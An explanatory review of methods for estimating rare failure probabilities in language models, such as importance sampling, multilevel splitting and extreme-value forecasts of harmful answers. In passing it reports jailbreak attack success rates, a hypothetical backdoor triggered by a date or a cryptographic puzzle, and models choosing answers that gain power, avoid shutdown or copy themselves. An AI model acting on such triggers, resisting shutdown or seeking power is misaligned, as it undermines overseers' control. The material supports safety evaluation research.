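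They choose the settings in a trial run on a tenth of the requests. They sample answers under random settings, keep the harmful ones and weight them by how likely the original model is to give them. Then they pick the settings that make those weighted answers most likely. Of the proposals the settings allow, this one is closest to the ideal, which would give only harmful answers. They use the same proposal for every request.

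On the StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 answers sampled from the proposal generally gave estimates close to those from 10,000 answers sampled directly, for all five models. Angell and colleagues say that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that about 500 samples can estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B made things up or flattered the user in response to harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of a nonexistent tree octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer behavior.

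The saving is much smaller than in the invented example, partly because real proposals are far from ideal and partly because the failures are more common. The saving is also hard to check for rarer failures. Even if 10 of 10,000 direct answers are harmful, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful direct answers, so their comparison provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000, such as the five-in-a-trillion estimate for Phi-4.

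### Covering all the ways to fail

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address the problem with proposal 2, which is that it finds one way to fail and neglects the others. They split the variance into two parts. For N answers, the squared typical error as a share of p is

(1/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful. D measures how much the proposal's mix of harmful answers differs from the original model's, and is zero if they match. In the example, r is about 0.5 for both proposals, so the first part is 1 for both. The second part is zero for proposal 1 and about 810,000 for proposal 2.

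Long answers make it harder to keep D small, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the proposal makes each of 20 tokens half as likely as the original model does, the weight is 2^20, or about a million.

Yang and colleagues train the proposal to fail more often, using the same KL penalty as RLHF to keep it close to the original model. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal settles on a few easy failures, and if it is too strong, the proposal rarely fails. They adjust the penalty's strength during training according to how uneven the observed weights are.

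The training uses a substitute score that rises gradually as the failure becomes more likely, so it doesn't require examples of the failure. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete data, the score could track how likely the agent is to issue a delete command. Some high-scoring runs wouldn't be failures, but they would only waste samples. Leaving out a whole kind of failure is worse, because the penalty can't bring it back. Nor would the omission be visible in the observed weights, just as 999 of 1,000 tests with proposal 2 would look fine.

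To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed rare events with known probabilities. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular rare token in a short text that starts with "Once upon a time". At every step, the model assigns a probability to that token, even if it picks another one. Summing these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of its chance of appearing. About a million ordinary texts were enough to measure a one-in-a-billion chance to within about 1%. This shortcut doesn't work for harm in general, because harm rarely depends on a single token.

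The table shows the number of samples needed for GPT-2 Small to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeated tests. The last column also counts the training of the proposal.

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from proposal | Total computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare token within 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times lower |
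| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times lower |
| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher |

The first row is an average over ten tokens, and the other rows are for texts of ten tokens. Each proposal needs 38,400 training samples, so the method is clearly worthwhile for very rare events but wasteful for common ones. It also works less well when an event can happen in several ways, such as three words appearing in any order.

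With Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, the reduction in samples was usually smaller but still large. For tokens with a probability of 1 to 10 in 100 million, it took 1,445 samples instead of 135 million.

These are the best-verified results for very rare events, but the events are harmless and easy to score. A factor of ten is also a wide margin. If the estimate is ten failures in a billion uses, the true rate could be anywhere from one to 100 in a billion. That is still precise enough to tell a failure that might happen once a year from one that happens every day.

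### Tilting toward extreme answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a method from physics that works without a second model. They give each answer a score s(y) and define a tilted distribution, in which high-scoring answers are more common:

P_λ(y) = P(y) × e^(λ s(y)) / Z(λ)

When λ is zero, this is the original model. Raising λ moves the distribution toward answers with extreme scores. Z(λ) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

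To sample from the tilted distribution, researchers start with an ordinary answer, cut it at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest. They keep the new version if it scores higher. If it scores lower, they keep it with probability e^(λ × change in score). With λ at 1, for example, they would keep a version that scores 2 points lower about 14% of the time. After many such edits, the answers follow the tilted distribution. They then raise λ a little and continue.

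Finally, they combine the samples from all the values of λ. A sample with score s gets the weight

w = 1 / Σ α_k e^(λ_k s) / Z(λ_k)

where α_k is the share of samples that came from λ_k, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the values of λ. P(y) has canceled out, because every tilted distribution is P(y) times a factor that depends only on the score. The Z values are unknown, but the samples at neighboring values of λ overlap enough to estimate them all together.

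Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on simple children's stories. They had it continue one story about a rhinoceros and measured how often the continuation became very hard to read, and how often the model assigned it an extremely high or low probability. Direct sampling and the tilted method each generated about 400 million tokens, but the tilted method reached results orders of magnitude rarer. According to the conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to find texts with an estimated chance of one in a hundred trillion.

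The samples also show what the failures look like. Many of the least readable stories repeated a syllable like "ru" dozens of times, yet the model assigned them fairly high probabilities. A developer could stop such text early by watching for repeated tokens.

Nobody has independently checked the smallest estimates. Doubling the number of edits changed some of them by almost their full value, so Dorman and colleagues say only that these estimates are likely to have the right order of magnitude.

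Yang and colleagues tried the method on five of their rare tokens. Its estimate was accurate for a token with a probability of about six in 10,000 and somewhat low for one at about one in 100,000. For the three rarer tokens, it never produced the token and estimated a probability of zero, even though it had passed the standard convergence check. Their own method's estimates were within 36% of the correct probability for all five tokens and required less computation.

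This comparison may be unfair to Dorman and colleagues, because the tilt was weak. It raised the frequency of the most common token only from 0.06% to 0.10%, and Yang and colleagues didn't tune it for each token. But the comparison shows that a chain of small edits can look finished even when it has missed a failure completely.

### Extending a trend from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix a model with a less safe variant in different proportions and measure how often the mixtures give harmful answers. They then extend the trend to the original model, without reweighting answers.

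One experiment used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a variant that no longer refuses. At each step, it averaged the two models' logits (the scores that determine the token probabilities), with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the variant. Once the harmful rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as α rose.

Suppose 10 of 100 answers are harmful at α = 0.4 and 1 of 100 at α = 0.55. The rate falls tenfold over this step of 0.15. If it keeps falling tenfold over each of the three remaining steps to α = 1, the original model, the predicted rate there is 1 in 100,000. But if 2 answers instead of 1 had been harmful at α = 0.55, the prediction would have been 16 in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri fit the line through more than two points when they can, which reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

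They tested the method on requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. For requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, they tried to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method did this as well as direct sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

The 30-fold saving applies to ranking requests, not to measuring their probabilities. The test measured how often a request that the model eventually answered got a higher estimate than one it never answered. If every estimate were 1,000 times too low, the result would be the same. A ranking is enough to decide which requests to examine first, but not to predict how many failures will occur in a billion uses.

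The method also did better than importance sampling. But Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the fully unsafe variant, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights under control, so the test doesn't show that extending a trend is better than well-tuned importance sampling. Importance sampling also becomes more accurate with more samples, while extending a straight line gives a wrong answer with any number of samples if the real trend bends before it reaches the original model. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

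### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements | Rarest events checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Answers only | A judge | Depends on the number of samples |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Activations and token probabilities | A judge that works on partial answers | Gives a lower limit only |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | A judge, examples of harmful and harmless prompts | About 1 in 10,000 |
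| Yang and colleagues | Weights | A judge, a gradual score to train on | About 1 in a billion |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answers, and a way to continue partial ones | A gradual score | About 1 in 100,000, in Yang and colleagues' test |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Logits | A judge, a less safe variant | About 1 in 100,000, mainly as a ranking |

Outside researchers can rarely see the weights of the most capable models, so developers would have to run most of these tests themselves or give evaluators special access. Dorman and colleagues' method is the main exception. But it needs a score with many levels, because labels of only "harmful" or "harmless" don't show whether the search is getting closer to a harmful answer.

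None of the methods can correct the judge's errors. Importance sampling, for example, estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, whether or not those flags are right.

A single wrongly flagged answer can also distort the estimate more than it would in direct sampling. In the earlier example, a refusal has a weight of about 2, while a harmful answer from proposal 1 has a weight of 0.00002. One wrongly flagged refusal among 1,000 answers would raise the estimate from ten in a million to about 0.2%. Such mistakes are easy to spot, because a person can read the flagged answers with the largest weights.

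Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They suggest extending the method to reasoning by including the reasoning in the weight, and to conversations by multiplying the weights of the model's turns. A simulated user's turns would cancel out because the user would behave the same way with either model. The formulas still hold for an agent that writes thousands of tokens, but finding a proposal that keeps the weights stable would be much harder because there are so many ratios to multiply.

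## How can the probability of a rare dangerous input be measured?

Researchers first specify how likely each possible input is. They can then search for inputs that cause the failure and correct the estimate for having searched, or extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. Both approaches have given useful estimates for simple failures as rare as one in a billion inputs. There is much less evidence that they work for serious harms and realistic prompts.

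Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem. An input x comes from a specified distribution D, the model M turns it into an output M(x), and a detector C returns 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D

Their models always choose the most likely token, so only the inputs vary. Yang and colleagues estimate how often a single prompt leads to failure, but acknowledge that the risk in real use may depend on a distribution of inputs.

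In Wu and Hilton's experiment, a "failure" just means the model's next token is a particular target token. They used eight input distributions, each of which draws the token at every position independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another random pieces of Python code ending in a colon, and a third "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. Such inputs are easy to define mathematically but don't resemble what people type.

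### Searching for the inputs

Wu and Hilton's simpler search method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), makes some input tokens more common. It samples inputs and calculates the gradient of the target token's logit (its score). The gradient shows roughly how much the logit would rise if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging over many inputs gives every possible token x at position i a score s(x), and the new probability of that token is proportional to

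p(x) × e^(s(x)/T)

where p(x) is its original probability and T controls how strongly the method favors high scores. With T at 1, a token that has a score of 3 and an original probability of 1% would rise to about 17% if all the others scored zero. The method repeats this with inputs from the new distribution. Finally, it runs the model on new samples and gives each failing input its importance weight.

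ITGIS changes each position separately, so it does badly when tokens matter only in combination. For example, the target might become likely only when the last two input tokens are the same. Wu and Hilton's other search method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), handles such cases by scoring whole inputs. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring changes that raise the target's logit.

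### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find a failing input. Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the model calculates its logits. It rescales these activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. It then finds the shortest change in the rescaled activations that would produce the target token, and splits each sample into two parts:

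v = a + b

Here *a* is the part of a sample that lies along this direction, and *b* is the rest. If the two parts are independent, any *a* could have occurred with any *b*, so *n* samples provide *n*² combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target. Sorting makes it possible to count the combinations that would do so without checking each one.

Suppose a failure requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 samples, we would expect about 6.6 with each unusual value, but almost certainly none with both. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives about 43 failures among 4.3 billion combinations, or one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if a and b are independent. Otherwise, the true probability could be as high as one in 10,000 if the unusual values tend to occur together, or zero if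 they never do.

### Which method worked better?

Wu and Hilton tested language models with one, two and four layers. For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, which is possible only because the models are small.

Each method was then limited to about 2^16 (65,536) model calls. If direct sampling used that many random inputs, a one-in-100,000 token would appear at least once in about half of all attempts, and a one-in-a-billion token in about one attempt out of 15,000.

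To grade the estimates, they used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss is zero when the estimate is exactly right, 1.4 when it is ten times too high and 6.7 when it is ten times too low. This makes sense for safety, where underestimates are usually worse. The loss also depends only on the ratio of p to q, so a tenfold error counts the same for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-100,000 event.

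The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* found that both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD. QLD beat a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. That baseline did barely better than guessing the same well-chosen probability for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

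The Center had hoped that activation-based methods would do better. In the forum discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a commenter who calls the Center's research program "our agenda" says the result is negative for the program, but adds that these were only the first experiments.

### Estimating without a failing example

Despite this result, the Center wants methods that don't need a failing input, because some failures may be impossible to find by searching. Its example is a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit code. No feasible amount of computation would find an input that gives a particular code, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. But if we treat the codes as random, we can easily estimate the probability as one in 2^256, or about one in 10^77.

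A dangerous model could have a trigger that is just as hard to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A red team might think to try different dates, but the Alignment Research Center points out that the trigger could also be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which the red team couldn't produce.

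An estimate that doesn't depend on finding examples of failing inputs could also help in training. If developers can calculate how the estimate changes with the model's weights, they can train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the model trains on the failing inputs that the search found. Activation extrapolation could reduce the probability of failures that no search has found.

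The Center mainly uses layer-by-layer activation modeling to illustrate how this might work. Researchers treat the detector as extra layers at the end of the model, so the combined network outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, they describe the inputs by a Gaussian distribution, with a mean for each number in the input and a covariance for each pair. They calculate the mean and covariance of the first layer's outputs, approximate those outputs by a new Gaussian, and repeat this for every layer. Their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is the resulting probability that the final output is 1.

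The Center itself calls this framework "fundamentally flawed", for two reasons. One is that it discards information about how the network computed each number. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next layer recomputes it and checks that the two answers match, which they always do. If the Gaussian fails to capture how the stored answer depends on the input, the method treats that answer as a coin flip and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

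The approximation may also include combinations of activations that no real input could produce, and so predict failures that can't happen. Restricting it to combinations that real inputs produce avoids this, but then it can give a catastrophe a positive probability only if one of those inputs causes a catastrophe, which brings back the problem of finding a failing input.

The idea has since worked in a much simpler setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied basic neural networks with random, untrained weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method tracks the means, covariances and higher-order cumulants of the activations, one layer at a time. The higher-order cumulants are statistics that describe how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution.

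For networks of fixed depth and width n, the method provably needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach a given accuracy, if the required accuracy is high enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, its squared error was sometimes less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation. Its advantage grew as events became rarer. But these results are for untrained networks, whose layers have unrelated weights and so are unlikely to repeat one another's computations in the way that caused the 50% error. Training could create relationships between the layers' weights, and the results don't show how well the method would handle them.

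### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, divides the path to a rare failure into steps that are each fairly likely. It needs a score s that rises as an input gets closer to causing the failure. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_m, where passing the last one counts as failure, the probability is

P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_m | s ≥ L_(m−1))

Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often random prompts make Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, write at least 20,000 tokens. They started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, all at least 878 tokens long. They then made small random changes to those prompts to generate 900 more whose answers were also at least 878 tokens long. From the combined 1,000, they again kept the 100 with the longest answers and repeated the process.

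| Level | Length to pass | Share of prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 4 | 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate used 3,700 prompts, and directly sampling that many would have found only one or two such answers.

The method saves more work as failures get rarer, since a failure that is ten times rarer needs only about one more level. But it derives all later prompts from the few it keeps early on, so it can permanently discard prompts that cause the worst failures if they look unpromising at first.

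The same approach works on unfinished answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) fix the prompt and copy partial answers that seem to be heading toward a failure.

### Splitting activations instead of text

For a single target token, a natural score is the gap between its logit and the highest other logit. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use this score to apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's test. They search through activations instead of text because activations are continuous, which allows small steps. They fit a distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, then move through it one level at a time until the target token has the highest logit.

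They criticize QLD for treating a and b as independent. Removing correlations doesn't make two quantities independent. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x completely determines x². Language model activations also have extreme outliers. When they tested QLD, its estimates were systematically too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

But their own method also assumes independence. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution separately to each coordinate of the rescaled activations, so it can miss connections between coordinates. They acknowledge this, and that the search may reach activations that no real text could produce.

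Parulekar and Liu also object to how Wu and Hilton graded the methods. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite if an estimate is zero, which often happens when importance sampling finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed each method's estimates with the formula ax^c + b, but they fitted its constants using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, keeps the penalty for a zero finite. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

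∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q

where ε is a tiny positive number. They multiply this by p^(α − 2) so that errors count about equally at every level of rarity. When α is 2 and ε is zero, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. When α is 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost nearly the same. Here are the penalties for a one-in-a-billion event, with their ε of 3.5 in a trillion for the new loss:

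| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | New loss with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times too low | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Zero | Infinite | About 30 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so someone unsure of the probability gets the best expected score by reporting their honest average estimate.

The choice of α changed which method performed best. With α at 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α at 2, QLD did better than their method because its high estimates avoided the large penalties for underestimation. Importance sampling's earlier success may therefore be partly due to the fitted correction, which turned its zeros into usable estimates.

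Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing a method based on which error is worse. Overestimating a catastrophic risk might cause an unnecessary delay, while underestimating it could lead to the release of a dangerous model. But a method that always overestimates could make every model look too dangerous to release.

Even the better methods can be far off for individual tokens. The typical spread of their errors ranged from a factor of about 4 to over 1,000. The "true" probabilities are also noisy because they come from 4.3 billion samples, in which a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times. But this noise is too small to explain most of the errors.

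### A learned score for jailbreaks

How close a prompt is to causing a harmful answer is much harder to measure than an answer's length. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score for this from labeled examples. It passes each answer through a judge model, records the model's activations, and measures how far they lie in the direction associated with jailbreaks.

The first test of SCARCE used images of handwritten digits, where small random changes made a classifier fail about 0.40% of the time. SCARCE's estimates also averaged about 0.40%, while splitting with a conventional score gave 0.96%.

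For language models, they imagine a population of users in which a fraction η are attackers. An automated attacker tries to jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B over as many as 20 turns, and the attacks succeed 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the turn. Wang and colleagues assume that other users cause almost no jailbreaks, so the overall probability is roughly

η × (success rate of attacks)

If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and 10% of attacks succeed, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000. Anyone could estimate the 10% by running about 900 attacks, with a typical error of one percentage point, and then multiply it by the assumed share of attackers. The failure is rare only because attackers are assumed to be rare, so this case is not a hard test of a method for finding rare failures.

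The learned score also doesn't identify jailbreaks perfectly, so Wang and colleagues estimate how often answers score above a cutoff, multiply that rate by precision (the share of those answers that are jailbreaks), and divide by recall (the share of jailbreaks that score above the cutoff). For example, if two answers in 10,000 score above the cutoff, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the estimated jailbreak rate is 1.6 in 10,000.

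With this correction, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values had an average uncertainty of about 28% in either direction, so the real accuracy could be much worse. The correction also depends on the kind of attack. On a different type of jailbreak, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and a new one based on labeled examples of that type reduced it to 2.9%. Developers wouldn't have such examples for an attack that nobody has seen.

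SCARCE's statistical guarantee covers only overestimates. If the estimate at each level isn't too high on average, then with 95% confidence the final result is at most 20 times the true probability. The result could still be far too low, which is the more dangerous error.

### Runaway answers in ten open models and two frontier models

Eshra and colleagues' framework, RARETRAP, needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models too. It creates each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens, using the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) of a separate surrogate model. A small change to the random numbers usually makes a small change to the prompt, as splitting requires.

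The table shows the estimates for ten open models, all made using the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. An answer counts as too long if it reaches 20,000 tokens, and as repetitive if its repetition score is at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Too long | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 22.5% |
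| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.1% | 5.7% |

Most of these failures are not rare. Eshra and colleagues ran 40 tests on the open models, using two surrogates for each model, and in 16 of the tests the first 200 prompts contained enough failures to stop. In the four cases where they compared splitting with direct sampling, the two methods' average estimates agreed. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures.

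The measured rate also depends heavily on the surrogate. Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote overlong answers to 0.9% of the prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B, but to 54.5% of those based on its own embeddings. A ranking of models with one surrogate may therefore not hold with another.

At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on one in 3,000. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest answers, hidden reasoning used up the entire token allowance, so the user would have received no text. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter, so the filter, rather than the model, may account for part of the difference.

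### How close are these tests to serious harm?

| Study | Inputs | Failure | Rarest failures in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Independent random tokens of eight kinds | One particular next token | 1 in a billion |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same as Wu and Hilton | One particular next token | 1 in a billion |
| Wang and colleagues | Attacks and harmless requests in a chosen proportion | A jailbreak | About 1 in 20,000 |
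| Eshra and colleagues | 40-token prompts based on a surrogate model | A very long or repetitive answer | About 1 in 4,000 |

The studies that measure probabilities as low as one in a billion use a harmless failure in tiny models. If a single token were dangerous, developers could block it. Runaway answers occur in frontier models and waste money and computing power, but they are far less serious than helping someone build a weapon. Jailbreaks can be that serious, but in SCARCE their rarity comes from an assumption about users.

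The Alignment Research Center suggests that a more complicated failure, such as "the model writes buggy code", could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code has bugs. A similar definition could cover dangerous advice, although splitting would also need a score with intermediate values.

Realistic inputs may be harder to get. A collection of real conversations doesn't include a formula for how likely each possible prompt is. Importance sampling over inputs needs that formula to calculate its weights, and splitting needs a way to change a prompt while keeping it realistic. The Center suggests using a separate generative model to write the inputs. Such a model assigns a probability to every prompt, but the estimate would then depend on how well the model imitates the unusual users who are most likely to cause a catastrophe.

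## Can failures that testing never saw be forecast?

Failures that testing never saw can sometimes be forecast, if the worst failures in use are more extreme cases of something testing did see. Researchers can measure how likely each test prompt is to get a harmful answer, see how fast the highest probabilities rise as prompts get rarer, and extend that trend to a much larger number of prompts. The forecast can be far too low when the worst prompts in use are of a kind the test didn't include.

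Unlike importance sampling, this method doesn't require anyone to make the model fail. Schwarzer and Niekum point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in February 2025. They start with each test prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer is harmful, and convert it into a score:

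ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from −2.9 when p is one in 100 million to −0.8 when p is 10%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Now let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The share above it is 1/n, and log(1/n) is −log n, so

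−log n = a Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

To forecast the worst of n prompts, we put n into this formula and convert the score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. One of its main theorems covers the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled. If its distribution settles down at all, it can approach only three families, whatever the sample came from. One of them is the Gumbel family, in which the chance of exceeding x is

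1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β)

Here μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, ε is tiny, so 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of ε is (μ − x)/β, a straight line in x. If the highest score in a large sample of prompts follows a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores is also straight on a log scale.

Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument for choosing the Gumbel family over the other two. The logarithm of a language model's loss tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the computation used to train it. Trying more prompts and keeping the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so it might follow a similar law.

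### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

Suppose a developer measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts. About one prompt in 100 reaches the tenth-highest probability, and about one in 1,000 reaches the highest. The fitted line passes through the first two rows of this table.

| One prompt in | Has a probability of at least | Score | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Measured |
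| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |

The line has a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so Q is −(11.51 − 14.28)/(−3.32), or −0.83. Each time the prompts get ten times rarer, the number of zeros in the probability halves, from eight to four to two to one.

If the developer had sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, all of them would almost certainly have been harmless. Yet among 100,000 prompts of the same kind, the worst would probably produce a harmful answer about one time in ten. But this forecast is sensitive to the few highest scores. If the one-in-1,000 probability had been one in 100,000, the forecast would have been about 1% instead of 10%.

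Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-prompt risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, which is 10% here.
- Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the line puts it at about one prompt in 5.4 million.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 prompts it averages about 43%.

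Aggregate risk is much higher than worst-prompt risk in this example because about ten prompts have a probability of 1% or more, and their chances add up. A developer would look at worst-prompt risk if worried about one prompt that spreads among users, and at aggregate risk if worried about a disaster that must never happen.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts. For two Claude models and their base models, the researchers made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which here means a bell curve through all the test scores instead of a line through the highest ones.

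The table shows the typical factor by which each forecast was wrong, in either direction.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behavior frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

The straight-line forecast came within a factor of ten of the true worst-prompt risk 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary of the work puts this figure at 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The straight-line forecast was too low in 34% of cases, while the log-normal forecast was too low in 72%.

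Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, the typical error was a factor of 47, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. In most of those cases, the forecast and the true risk were probably both tiny, because the average difference between them across all forecasts was less than two percentage points. The typical error fell with more test prompts, from a factor of about 100 with 100 prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

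These results mostly use proxies for harm. In the worst-prompt and aggregate tests, p was the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing part of the dangerous information. Calculating this takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In the behavior-frequency tests, p was the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This is realistic only if an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

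A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts for the worst prompt were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.5. When no test prompt had a probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time. An answer can contain the word without being useful, so this count is still a proxy.

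### Forecasting power-seeking choices

The method also worked on behavior nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary roles, such as sales or medical assistant. They then asked it two-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency offers it a choice between analyzing data for existing policies and writing new ones.

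For single questions, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned choice more likely than not. In those cases, the errors rose to 14 points for the forecast and 18 for the log-normal fit. For scores that combined ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choices on a short quiz may also be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

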